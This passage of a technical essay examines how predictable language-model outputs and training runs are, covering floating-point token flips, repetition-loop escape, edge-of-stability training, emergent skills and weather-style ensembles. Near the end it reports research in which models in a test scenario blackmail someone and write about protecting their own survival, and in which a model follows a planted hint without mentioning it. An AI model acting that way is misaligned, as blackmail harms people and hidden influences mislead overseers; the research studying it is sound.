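A coarse-grained prediction, such as whether an answer will be correct, can still hold when a token flips, but how often it does depends on the task. One of these models, with 3 billion weights, wrote identical programs in the two formats on only 26 percent of a set of programming tasks, but on 98 percent of the tasks, both programs passed the tests or both failed. The model solves about half of these tasks, so the results do not match simply because it fails every task. On grade-school math problems, changing the format changed whether the final answer was correct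 in 19 percent of cases.

Du and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to predict which repairs would help. If flips come from near-ties at the final step, recalculating only the two leading logits in FP32 should work as well as recalculating all of them, while merging nearly equal logits into one value should not help. They also predicted that extending the FP32 calculation to earlier layers would reduce agreement. All three predictions were correct, and the extension lowered agreement from 63 to 44 percent. Their account let them predict how each repair would change the number of texts that diverge, but not what a text will contain after a flip.

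Operators can remove this uncertainty. Du and colleagues found that standard deterministic settings made repeated runs identical to the last bit, as long as the number format stayed the same. The order of additions also depends on the hardware and the batch size, so operators have to hold those fixed too, which makes it harder to move work between machines or group requests efficiently.

Getting the same text on different machines requires higher-precision arithmetic. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16, and outputs still differed on 2.2 percent of problems. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverged. Du and colleagues, using a different GPU, found that calculating everything in FP32 made responses 38 percent slower.

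Using FP32 only for the final step, and only when the two leading logits were within 0.001 of each other, slowed responses by less than 4 percent and raised exact agreement between the formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared once the software processed eight or more requests together.

### Is generation chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues conclude that language models show the hallmarks of chaos, but their measurements support only part of this. In about 90 percent of the pairs of runs they compared, the activations stayed close together, and sometimes moved closer, for as long as the two texts matched. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over that stretch was negative. When the first different token appeared, the distance between the activations jumped and soon reached its maximum. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, and the team writes that discrete tokens prevent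 a robust estimate of the exponent. They therefore also use the first-divergence time, a more robust measure that counts the tokens before two texts first differ. All these comparisons of whole runs come from one model.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They introduced a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" and estimated it by nudging single activations in a model with 14 billion weights while it read the sentence "Cats are animals". Early layers mostly shrank the nudge, and deeper layers tended to amplify it. Jaca and colleagues saw perturbations shrink in the last layers of other models, so this pattern may not be general.

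Li and colleagues define a second exponent for generation but report no value for it. To test sensitivity to starting conditions, they set the smallest 5 percent of activations to zero in every layer, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent. A test for chaos would slightly change the starting state and leave the rule that updates it unchanged. Their intervention disrupts the calculation at every layer, which could lower accuracy even in a system with no chaos.

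In November 2026 Farid still listed the Lyapunov exponent of generation as unmeasured. The closest result Farid reports is by Jones (2026), who modified generation by feeding back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. Without a discrete choice of token to remove small differences, the system was chaotic under some settings, with positive finite-time exponents, and repeated itself regularly under others.

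Ordinary generation is sensitive, since a rounding error can change the rest of a text. Calling it chaotic would also imply that small differences grow exponentially on average. In greedy decoding, most small differences never affect the text, and those that do change a whole token at once. The flip rate per token, which is how often such a change occurs, is therefore a better guide to the forecast horizon than the Lyapunov formula. Anyone running the model can also see the gap between the two highest logits at every step, and a small gap marks a place where the text could easily have gone another way.

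### What remains uncertain when the arithmetic is exact

Greedy decoding gives the same text every time if the arithmetic is identical. But many services choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes texts diverge much faster than rounding does. If two independent draws have a 90 percent chance of matching at each token, about half of all pairs will have diverged by the seventh token. Software generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the choices. Without the seed, a forecaster can predict only how probable each text is.

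Inputs are harder to know in advance. A developer does not know what users will ask next month, or what a web page will contain when the model's software retrieves it. More exact arithmetic does not reduce this uncertainty, and a forecast made before the model is in use has to cover the whole range of inputs that might arrive.

Even someone who knows the input, the weights and the seed still has to contend with model error if the forecast relies on a simplified explanation of the network. Suppose that an explanation gives the right token 99 percent of the time and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it reproduces 100 tokens in a row is

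0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 percent. For 1,000 tokens the chance is about 1 in 23,000. An even chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens would require an accuracy of about 99.93 percent on each one. Real mistakes probably cluster in difficult passages, so some texts would allow much longer correct stretches than this calculation suggests and others much shorter ones.

Testing such an explanation one token at a time can hide the problem. If researchers supply the network's actual text before each prediction, the score stays at 99 percent however long the text is, because they correct every mistake before the next prediction. If each prediction instead has to build on the earlier predictions, the first mistake changes the text on which all later ones depend. A high score for single tokens is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast a whole response.

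### Repetition loops and the law of escape

Some texts become easier to predict as they get longer, because language models often fall into loops, repeating the same passage. This is especially common at low temperatures, where temperature (T) is the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Farid had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the larger of the two Pythia models each continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically a little over 20 tokens long.

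The way the software samples tokens leads to a formula for how likely a text is to leave its loop. The software divides every logit by T and picks a token with logit z with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the token that continues the loop leads its competitors by gaps of Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. Each competitor is then e^(−Δ/T) times as likely as the loop token, and the probability of staying in the loop at this step is

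p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ₁/T) + e^(−Δ₂/T) + …).

Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens in one cycle gives the chance of completing the cycle. At low temperatures the smallest gap in the cycle, Δ, matters far more than the others, and the chance of escaping during the cycle is approximately

r ≈ m e^(−Δ/T),

where m is the number of competitors that share the smallest gap. Chemists know this form as the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules have to overcome. With one competitor and a gap of 3, the chance of escape is about 5 percent per cycle at a temperature of 1, but only 0.25 percent at 0.5.

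The barrier gets higher as the loop repeats. In GPT-2 the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In most loops a curve that levels off described this growth better than one that keeps rising. Once the gap has settled at some final value D, the loop has an even chance of lasting N cycles when N × m e^(−D/T) equals ln 2. Solving for the temperature gives

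T ≈ D / ln(mN / ln 2).

Waiting much longer lowers the temperature needed for escape only a little, because N is inside a logarithm. For GPT-2, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

Farid then tested how little information a forecast of this temperature needs. The forecast used three numbers for each loop, all from a single greedy run: the starting gap, the value where it settled, and how quickly it settled. It also used one number fitted once for each model, the effective number of chances to escape per cycle. The predicted temperatures had a median error of 9 to 25 percent for horizons of 4 to 256 cycles, but the error was 30 to 50 percent for a single cycle.

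Farid measured these errors against a full calculation that used every logit at every step of the loop. That calculation agreed with repeated random sampling to within the expected sampling error. One greedy run can therefore replace many sampled runs for estimating how long a loop will last at a given temperature.

The forecast works because a loop keeps bringing the model back to nearly the same state, with its activations and logits settling into a repeating cycle. The formula gives the chance of leaving the loop but doesn't predict the text that follows. It also needs the greedy run as an input, and Farid leaves open whether anyone could predict a loop from the prompt and weights alone.

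Temperature also affects a text's general character in a regular way. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was not much more repetitive than human writing and not much harder for a second language model to predict. By this measure, 82 percent of GPT-2's texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, but fewer than 25 percent were coherent at 0.6, where they tended to be too repetitive, or at 0.9, where they tended to be too erratic.

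The escape law applies only to exact repetition. Farid gave 18 math problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. At a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and on 13 of the problems it reached its 1,024-token limit. None of these texts ended in an exact loop, so they had no fixed cycle of gaps that could be used to calculate when the model would move on.

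## Can the outcome of a training run be forecast?

A developer about to use months of computing time to train a network would like to know what the training will produce. Training repeats one kind of update to the network's weights many thousands of times, so small differences between two runs might grow, as they do in the weather. Some features of the result may still be predictable.

### Training as an iterated map

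Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and L(θ) for its loss, the average error on the training examples. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

η is the step size, or learning rate. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, because calculating the loss on all of them would take too long.

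Chance enters this calculation in several places. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Image models often train on pictures that the software has randomly flipped or shifted. The hardware adds rounding differences, for the same reasons as in generation. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, held all of these fixed and confirmed that two runs then ended with identical weights. This let them change one thing at a time and see its effect.

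### One changed weight

Their main experiment used a 20-layer image classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both versions to the end on the same batches in the same order. Changing the weights at the start of training by only 0.01 percent of their size led the two networks to different solutions, and so did changing a single weight out of about a million. The single-weight change was far smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so repeating a run with the same seed does not guarantee the same network unless the arithmetic is also identical.

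The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes had much less effect when the team applied them 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about 10 percent as large as the initial weights still separated the two networks.

Kwok and colleagues measured the separation in four ways. The simplest was the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. They also blended the two networks, giving one a share α and the other 1 − α, and recorded how much worse the blend was than its ingredients:

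barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)].

If both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, every blend of them performs about as well as they do, so the barrier is close to zero. A large barrier means a ridge separates them.

A barrier can be misleading because two networks that do the same thing may have very different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. For the third measure, the team therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible and computed the barrier again. For the fourth, they ignored the weights and compared the activations near the end of the two networks on the same images.

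Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, although the same method does lower them somewhat for networks that start from different random weights. The two networks' activations also differed, and more so after earlier and larger changes. When the team averaged the networks' outputs, accuracy was higher the more their activations differed, which suggests that the networks made different mistakes. The evidence favors a real difference in function, though a better matching method might still find a similarity that this one missed.

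Yet the networks' average accuracy on new images was between 88 and 90 percent under every training setup. A forecaster could have predicted that accuracy, but probably not which images a particular network would get wrong.

Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity a butterfly effect, but it is not chaos in the strict sense, because neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, as a positive Lyapunov exponent would imply. The sensitive period is also short, whereas weather is always sensitive. Using larger batches, using a wider and shallower network, and raising the step size more slowly at the start all made training more stable. None of these changes removed the sensitivity at the very beginning, and neither did combining the wider network with the slower start.

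Fine-tuning, or training an already trained network further on a new task, is usually far more stable than training from random weights. For image networks, longer earlier training made fine-tuning more stable still, but language models did not follow this pattern. When the team fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the version with two million steps of earlier training ended with larger barriers than the versions with 20,000 or 200,000 steps. Longer earlier training could also make OLMo, a newer model with a billion weights, less stable when fine-tuned to solve math problems.

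### Why the curvature settles near a threshold

The final weights may be unpredictable, but one property of the path that leads to them is surprisingly regular. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along the most sharply curved direction is about ½λq², where q is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The slope is then λq, and one step of gradient descent gives

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ − ηλqₜ = (1 − ηλ)qₜ.

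The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature λ has to be below 2/η, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance by −0.9, so the network overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and every step lands farther away.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually reaches this threshold and continues without failing. They trained networks on all the examples at every step. The largest curvature, which they call the sharpness, rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. When they reduced the step size in the middle of a run, the sharpness rose again and stopped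 at the new threshold. We can therefore forecast, without running the network, that halving the step size should double the final sharpness if the run is long enough for the sharpness to reach the threshold.

Damian and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the hovering as a feedback between the oscillation and the curvature. In the two-variable form that Farid gives, and with the constants simplified, it is

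qₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ)qₜ
λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(a − bqₜ²).

Here a measures how strongly training increases the curvature, and b measures how strongly the oscillation reduces it. While q is small, the curvature rises. Once the curvature passes 2/η, q changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When q² exceeds a/b, the curvature starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the cycle begins again.

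This account applies near the threshold. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the account doesn't explain why training moves toward the threshold from an arbitrary start, and proposes an explanation based on pairs of consecutive steps. For forecasting, the average path may be more useful than the oscillation around it. Farid reports that Cohen and colleagues derived an equation in 2024 for the path averaged over time, and that it predicts the loss curves of real networks.

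### A loss spike in a network with two weights

The same threshold can produce a loss spike, a sudden jump in the error during training. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) showed this in a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product should equal 1. The loss, (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, is zero along the floor of a valley, where w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where it equals 2.

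Farid worked through the example with a step size of 0.95, which puts the threshold at 2/0.95, or about 2.11. The run starts near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4, where the product is about 0.64, the loss is 0.064 and the curvature is 2.74, well above the threshold. The first step overshoots and takes the product to about 1.65. The second overshoots by more, taking the product to about −0.15 and the loss to 0.66, about ten times its starting value.

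These jumps also carry the weights along the valley to a less curved part. After the third step the product is about 1.16. The overshoots then gradually shrink, and the run settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the threshold. Each step there multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 0.95 × 2.01 = −0.91.

From the mechanism, we can predict that this run can settle only where the curvature is at most 2.11. We can also predict that no part of the valley floor would be stable with a step size above 1, because the curvature is never less than 2. Large language models have loss spikes too. When training PaLM, Google's engineers dealt with them by going back to an earlier copy of the weights and skipping some of the data. Farid leaves open whether these spikes have the same cause.

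### A small transformer at the edge of stability

Farid tested the simple theory on a single-layer language model trained on all its data at every step. He used 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4, each with three seeds that changed both the initial weights and the data. For each seed, training worked at 48 of the step sizes, and the loss diverged at the other eight. In the runs that worked, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times the predicted value of 2/η, where η is the step size, with a median of 1.07. The theory therefore predicted the sharpness fairly well at all the step sizes where training worked.

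The details were more complicated than in the two-variable map, which follows only one direction. In 26 runs Farid examined more closely, two to six directions had curvature above 2/η at the same time, and the sharpest was 5 to 14 percent above it. The sharpest direction also changed almost completely from one step to the next. But the average curvature along the steps the network took was within 0.2 percent of 2/η in every run. At small step sizes the loss alternated regularly between higher and lower values, and at larger ones it oscillated irregularly.

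The theory was least useful for predicting which step sizes would fail. With one seed, every step size from 2.04 upward diverged. With another, 1.68 diverged but 2.47 worked. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) found that the boundary between success and failure in a small network is fractal, with finer structure at every magnification. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in the step size can determine whether a run works.

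### Smooth losses and scattered skills

Developers of large models rely mostly on a different kind of forecast, the scaling law. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to a larger size. A common form is

L(N) ≈ E + A/N^c,

where N is the number of weights, E is the loss that no increase in size would remove, and A and c come from the fit. If c were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many weights would have half the excess loss above E. This forecast requires no knowledge of the network's mechanism. It resembles a climate prediction, because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens and says nothing about the answer to any one question.

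*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed that average loss and performance on a single skill can vary in different ways across training runs. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. The losses on the training text formed one smooth cluster. But when a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the scores on that test formed two clusters. Some models scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

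A strict scoring rule can create such gaps artificially by counting almost correct answers as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the models assigned to the right answers, and still found two clusters. The split seems real, at least near the point where a model has barely enough data or capacity to learn the skill. With more than 20 percent test data, all 80 models learned the format.

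The seed can also determine which of two rules a model learns. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?", which could result from moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first one. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "The bird that can sing does fly", where the second rule produces "Can the bird that sing does fly?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences gave indirect evidence for one or the other.

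In one setup, 90 percent of these hints favored the correct rule. Most six-layer models learned that rule and scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some scored zero. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. A developer could not have told from accuracy on the training questions alone which rule a six-layer model had learned.

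Zhao and colleagues argue that this randomness explains some of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models. In an addition task, the most common score across runs jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. With only one run at each size, the skill would have seemed to appear suddenly, and a different seed could have changed the size at which it appeared. A forecast for such a skill should therefore be a probability, which takes many runs to estimate.

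The time at which a skill appears also varies. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

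The team linked these jumps to attention. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a skill appeared and inserted them into a copy of the same model saved just before. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. This identifies what the earlier copy was missing, but it requires patterns from after the jump, so it can't predict when the jump will happen.

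The order of events may be easier to predict than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appeared in a fairly consistent order in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, across model families and training data. The study also forecast how performance on some composite tasks would change during training. It did this without testing the models on those tasks, by measuring how similar the models' internal representations of them were to their representations of other tasks.

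### Does the mechanism give earlier warning than the loss?

Researchers first looked for internal warning signs in grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly begins to generalize. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers use Fourier transforms to do modular addition. They then defined progress measures, which track how far this mechanism has developed. The mechanism behind the sudden improvement grew gradually while performance on new examples was still poor, and the network later removed its memorized answers.

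These measures depend on knowing the finished mechanism, so researchers can define them only after a first network of that kind has grokked. Barez and colleagues describe a theory that explains why grokking happens by comparing how efficiently the memorizing and generalizing circuits use their weights. The theory predicted two effects before researchers had seen them. In one, a network that has already learned to generalize loses the ability when it continues training on too little data.

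Other groups have looked for warning signs that do not require a known mechanism. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In 11 of 13 runs on a language task, this quantity rose sharply before the network began to generalize. The rise came no later than about halfway to grokking. But only one of the 13 runs failed to grok, which is too few to show how often the signal gives a false alarm.

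*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested such signals more strictly on 466 grokking runs and found that two of them worked only as long as their usual correlation with the outcome held. The overall size of the weights gave useful warning in ordinary runs, but the median warning time fell to zero when an intervention kept the weights from changing size in the usual way. Another measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs, because it had mostly detected the experimental intervention.

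Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers a more general way to compare solutions, based on how much the weights can vary around each one without raising the loss much. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent k is called the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the allowed values of w span 2ε^(1/2), so k is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they span 2ε^(1/4), so k is 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the spans are 0.02 and 0.2, so the range of allowed values is ten times as wide for the solution with the lower coefficient.

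Given n training examples, the theory assigns each solution a free energy of about nL + k ln n, where L is its loss and k its coefficient, and favors the solution with the lower free energy. If two solutions have the same loss but their coefficients differ by 10, then with 1,000 examples the theory favors the simpler one by a factor of 1,000¹⁰. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applied this to small networks that learn modular addition. Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient peaked before the networks generalized and then fell. It was computed from the training data alone, so it can be a warning sign even without test examples. However, the theory explains which solution is preferable, and Cullen and colleagues treat when training will reach it as a separate question.

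Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to answer that second question by testing the hypothesis that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, much as the Arrhenius law describes escape from a repetition loop. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction, but the times were widely scattered around it. In another type of small network, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada defined a transition. The calculation also uses the free energy after grokking, so even a better fit would have explained the timing only in hindsight.

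The strongest evidence for early warning comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so that a text reading A B C A B continues with C. Barez and colleagues describe models in which induction heads formed during a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts when they form, whatever the size of the model, though it predicts the same time for every random seed.

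To explain the differences between seeds, Howe used the known fact that an induction head depends on a previous-token head, an attention head in an earlier layer that attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds, and they learned to copy repeated text after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The order in which the models formed previous-token heads almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy.

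A rule based on the loss curve ranked the seeds equally well, to three decimal places. But its median warning time was only 50 steps, even with the best possible threshold chosen by Howe in hindsight, so in effect it detected the change as it happened. Knowing the mechanism gave about twenty times as much warning.

Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without changing it further. For each model, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the skill would appear. The skill appeared within that window in all ten wider models and in nine of the ten models trained on a different artificial language.

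The previous-token head could also give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained ten models on it that could not develop the copying skill. The head still formed in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying behavior. In models that could learn the skill, the combined signal put all ten seeds in the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

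Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the skill, so a fixed delay no longer worked. Howe found that the ratio of the two times was more stable. The skill appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 would put the skill near step 5,950. When Howe tested a new learning rate, the skill appeared within the predicted range in all five runs. Howe has no established explanation for the ratio.

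All of these runs involved one skill in very small models. Public copies of larger models, with up to about a billion weights, show the same order of events, but each setup has too few runs to test forecasts for individual seeds. The method also works only for skills whose earlier stages are known, and for most of the abilities that developers worry about, nobody has yet identified a part that forms first.

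## What can many runs together predict that one run cannot?

You can't estimate an event's probability from a single run, so weather forecasters run a model many times with small differences and use the share of runs in which the event occurs as its probability. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble. The same method works for texts and training runs.

### From one weather forecast to fifty

Leith (1974) found that the average of several forecasts, each started from a slightly different state, was more accurate than a single forecast. This was mostly because averaging damps small-scale detail, which is often wrong, and keeps the more predictable large patterns.

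A short calculation shows how much averaging can help. Suppose that the real weather and each of N forecasts are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance V. The squared error of a single forecast is then 2V on average, because the forecast and the weather both vary. The squared error of the average of N forecasts is

V(1 + 1/N),

which is 1.125V for eight forecasts and 1.02V for fifty. No number of runs gets it below V, which is the uncertainty that remains given what forecasters know.

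An average also hides the range of outcomes, which is often what people need to know. If protection costs C and prevents a loss L, it pays to act whenever the probability of the event is above C/L. Someone who can prevent a loss of $1,000 for $100 should act at any probability above 10 percent, even when the most likely outcome is that nothing happens.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US weather service began issuing ensemble forecasts in 1992. ECMWF had tried changing the starting state at random in the 1980s, but the forecasts stayed too similar to be useful (Buizza and Richardson, 2017, *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*). Most random changes hardly grow. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007) report in *Ensemble Forecasting* that one atmospheric model with 1,449 variables had only about 100 positive Lyapunov exponents, where a positive exponent means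 that small changes in a given direction grow on average. ECMWF therefore switched to singular vectors, the perturbations that grow fastest over a fixed period such as two days.

Forecasters also have to allow for model error. Some combine different models, some vary uncertain settings within one model, and some add random changes to the calculation as it runs. ECMWF's ensemble has one unperturbed forecast and 50 perturbed ones.

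The spread of the forecasts varies with the weather. Leutbecher and Palmer show two ensembles for Hurricane Katrina, which reached the coast near New Orleans on August 29, 2005. The predicted tracks fanned out widely in the ensemble that started at midnight on August 26, but were much closer together in the one that started twelve hours later. The hurricane followed a path near the later ensemble's most common prediction.

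### When to trust the spread

An ensemble is reliable if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, it should rain on about 40 percent of the days with a 40 percent forecast of rain. Someone who forecasts the long-term average frequency of rain every day is also reliable, so a good ensemble should also be as sharp as possible while staying reliable. In a sharp ensemble, the forecasts lie close together when the weather is predictable.

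Reliability also implies a relation between spread and error. Suppose that five forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20 degrees. Their mean is 17, and their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4. The spread is the square root of this, or 2 degrees. If the real temperature is a draw from the same distribution as the N forecasts, then over many days

average squared error of the mean = (N + 1)/(N − 1) × average squared spread.

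With five forecasts, the factor is 6/4, so the typical error should be √6, or about 2.4 degrees. With fifty, it is 51/49, so the error and spread should be almost equal. If the typical error on such days were 4 degrees, the ensemble would be overconfident.

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018) found in *Flow-Dependent Reliability* that spread and error now largely match in ECMWF's forecasts of mid-latitude weather patterns up to at least ten days ahead. But this match is an average over all weather situations, and an ensemble can be overconfident in some and underconfident in others. To check for this, Leutbecher and Palmer sorted an older set of forecasts into 20 groups by spread. The spread predicted the error fairly well at five and ten days. At two days, the error was smaller than the spread in the high-spread groups and larger than the spread in the low-spread groups.

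### Forecasting without the equations

Neural networks can now produce good ensembles without being given the equations of the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes one that ECMWF runs alongside its physics-based ensemble. It learned from decades of weather records, and its forecasts differ from one another partly because the software adds random noise inside the network. It improved forecasts by up to 25 percent, although the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting wind speed near the ground.

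Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, got similar results with three small networks that took less than three days to train on one GPU. Their randomness comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at every step. During training, the network made two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each quantity, and the training program compared them with the true value y using the score

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2,

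where lower is better. If y lies between the two forecasts, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the distance from y to the nearer forecast. A network whose two forecasts always agree therefore pays for every error in full. One whose forecasts vary wildly also does badly, because both will often land far away on the same side of y. On average, the score is lowest when the network's forecasts vary exactly as much as the weather does, given the starting state.

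Cheon tested the networks on weather from 2022. The networks scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96 percent of 570 combinations of variable and forecast length, and their ratio of spread to error was 0.99. Making these forecasts and checking their reliability did not require explaining how the networks work.

The learned ensembles still depend on physics for their starting state. According to ECMWF, its network starts from the output of a system that combines observations with a physics-based model. Learned ensembles can also be wrong in ways that the usual scores miss. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a network to forecast sea level at eight places on the US East Coast. It did better than random draws from past records at each place, but worse than those draws at predicting how the places vary together.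 Forecasts that are good for each city could therefore mislead an emergency planner who needs the chance of flooding in two cities at once.

Howard and Barnes could generate as much data as they wanted for a simplified atmosphere with 40 variables, but more data did not solve the problem. They then compared each method's skill at predicting the joint pattern with its skill at predicting single variables. At the same spread, the ratio was 0.91 for an ensemble run from the true equations and 0.75 for the learned one. A simple linear regression had the same weakness, so it may be common to methods that learn from data, but both experiments used small networks. At ECMWF, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) are also trying to combine the two approaches. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, they steer the large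 patterns of the physics-based ensemble toward the learned forecasts and leave the smaller ones to the equations.

### Resampling a text from the middle

For a language model, the simplest ensemble is a set of answers to the same question. If 60 of 100 answers are "B", the next one has about a 60 percent chance of being "B". Researchers can also keep the text of one answer up to some point and generate many continuations from there. Repeating this at every point shows where the final answer was decided.

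In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They took one answer to each question and, at every position, looked for alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent. They generated 30 continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

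One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Through the first 33 tokens, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the next token the model began to write "Mia Sara", and from then on nearly all continuations ended with that wrong answer. A statistical test found at least one such sudden shift in 63 percent of answers on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, 43 percent on a general knowledge test and none on a task about coin flips. Some shifts happened at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

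The team also estimated the chance that a model would finish an answer without picking a token that would greatly change the distribution of final answers. This chance averaged only 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task, because small risks at each token compound over a text. A model can therefore seem certain of its answer by the end of a text even though a second run would often have produced a different one.

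Other shifts are gradual. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They picked texts in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each text into a prompt with no hint and generated 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible for the change. The hint seems to have influenced many small decisions. Each estimate is rough, because with 100 continuations, a probability near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points, but the rise appeared across the whole set of questions.

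Resampling can also correct an explanation based on a single text. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone and write sentences about protecting their own survival. In four models, they resampled 100 times at each sentence and looked at continuations in which the sentence's idea never came back. Removing the sentences about survival barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, though a reader of one text would naturally take those sentences as the reason. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

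Researchers can use these experiments to identify which parts of the text matter without looking at any weights or activations. But the forecasts take far more compute than the run they predict, and someone has to repeat the experiments for every new question.

### Many seeds, one accuracy

The image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues trained had similar accuracy but seemed to make different mistakes. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that many runs differ only in their random seed, and that a test has 10,000 images. Every run gets 8,000 of them right, and each of the other 2,000 is a coin flip, independent of the rest. The average accuracy is 90 percent, and its standard deviation across runs is

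√(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22 images,

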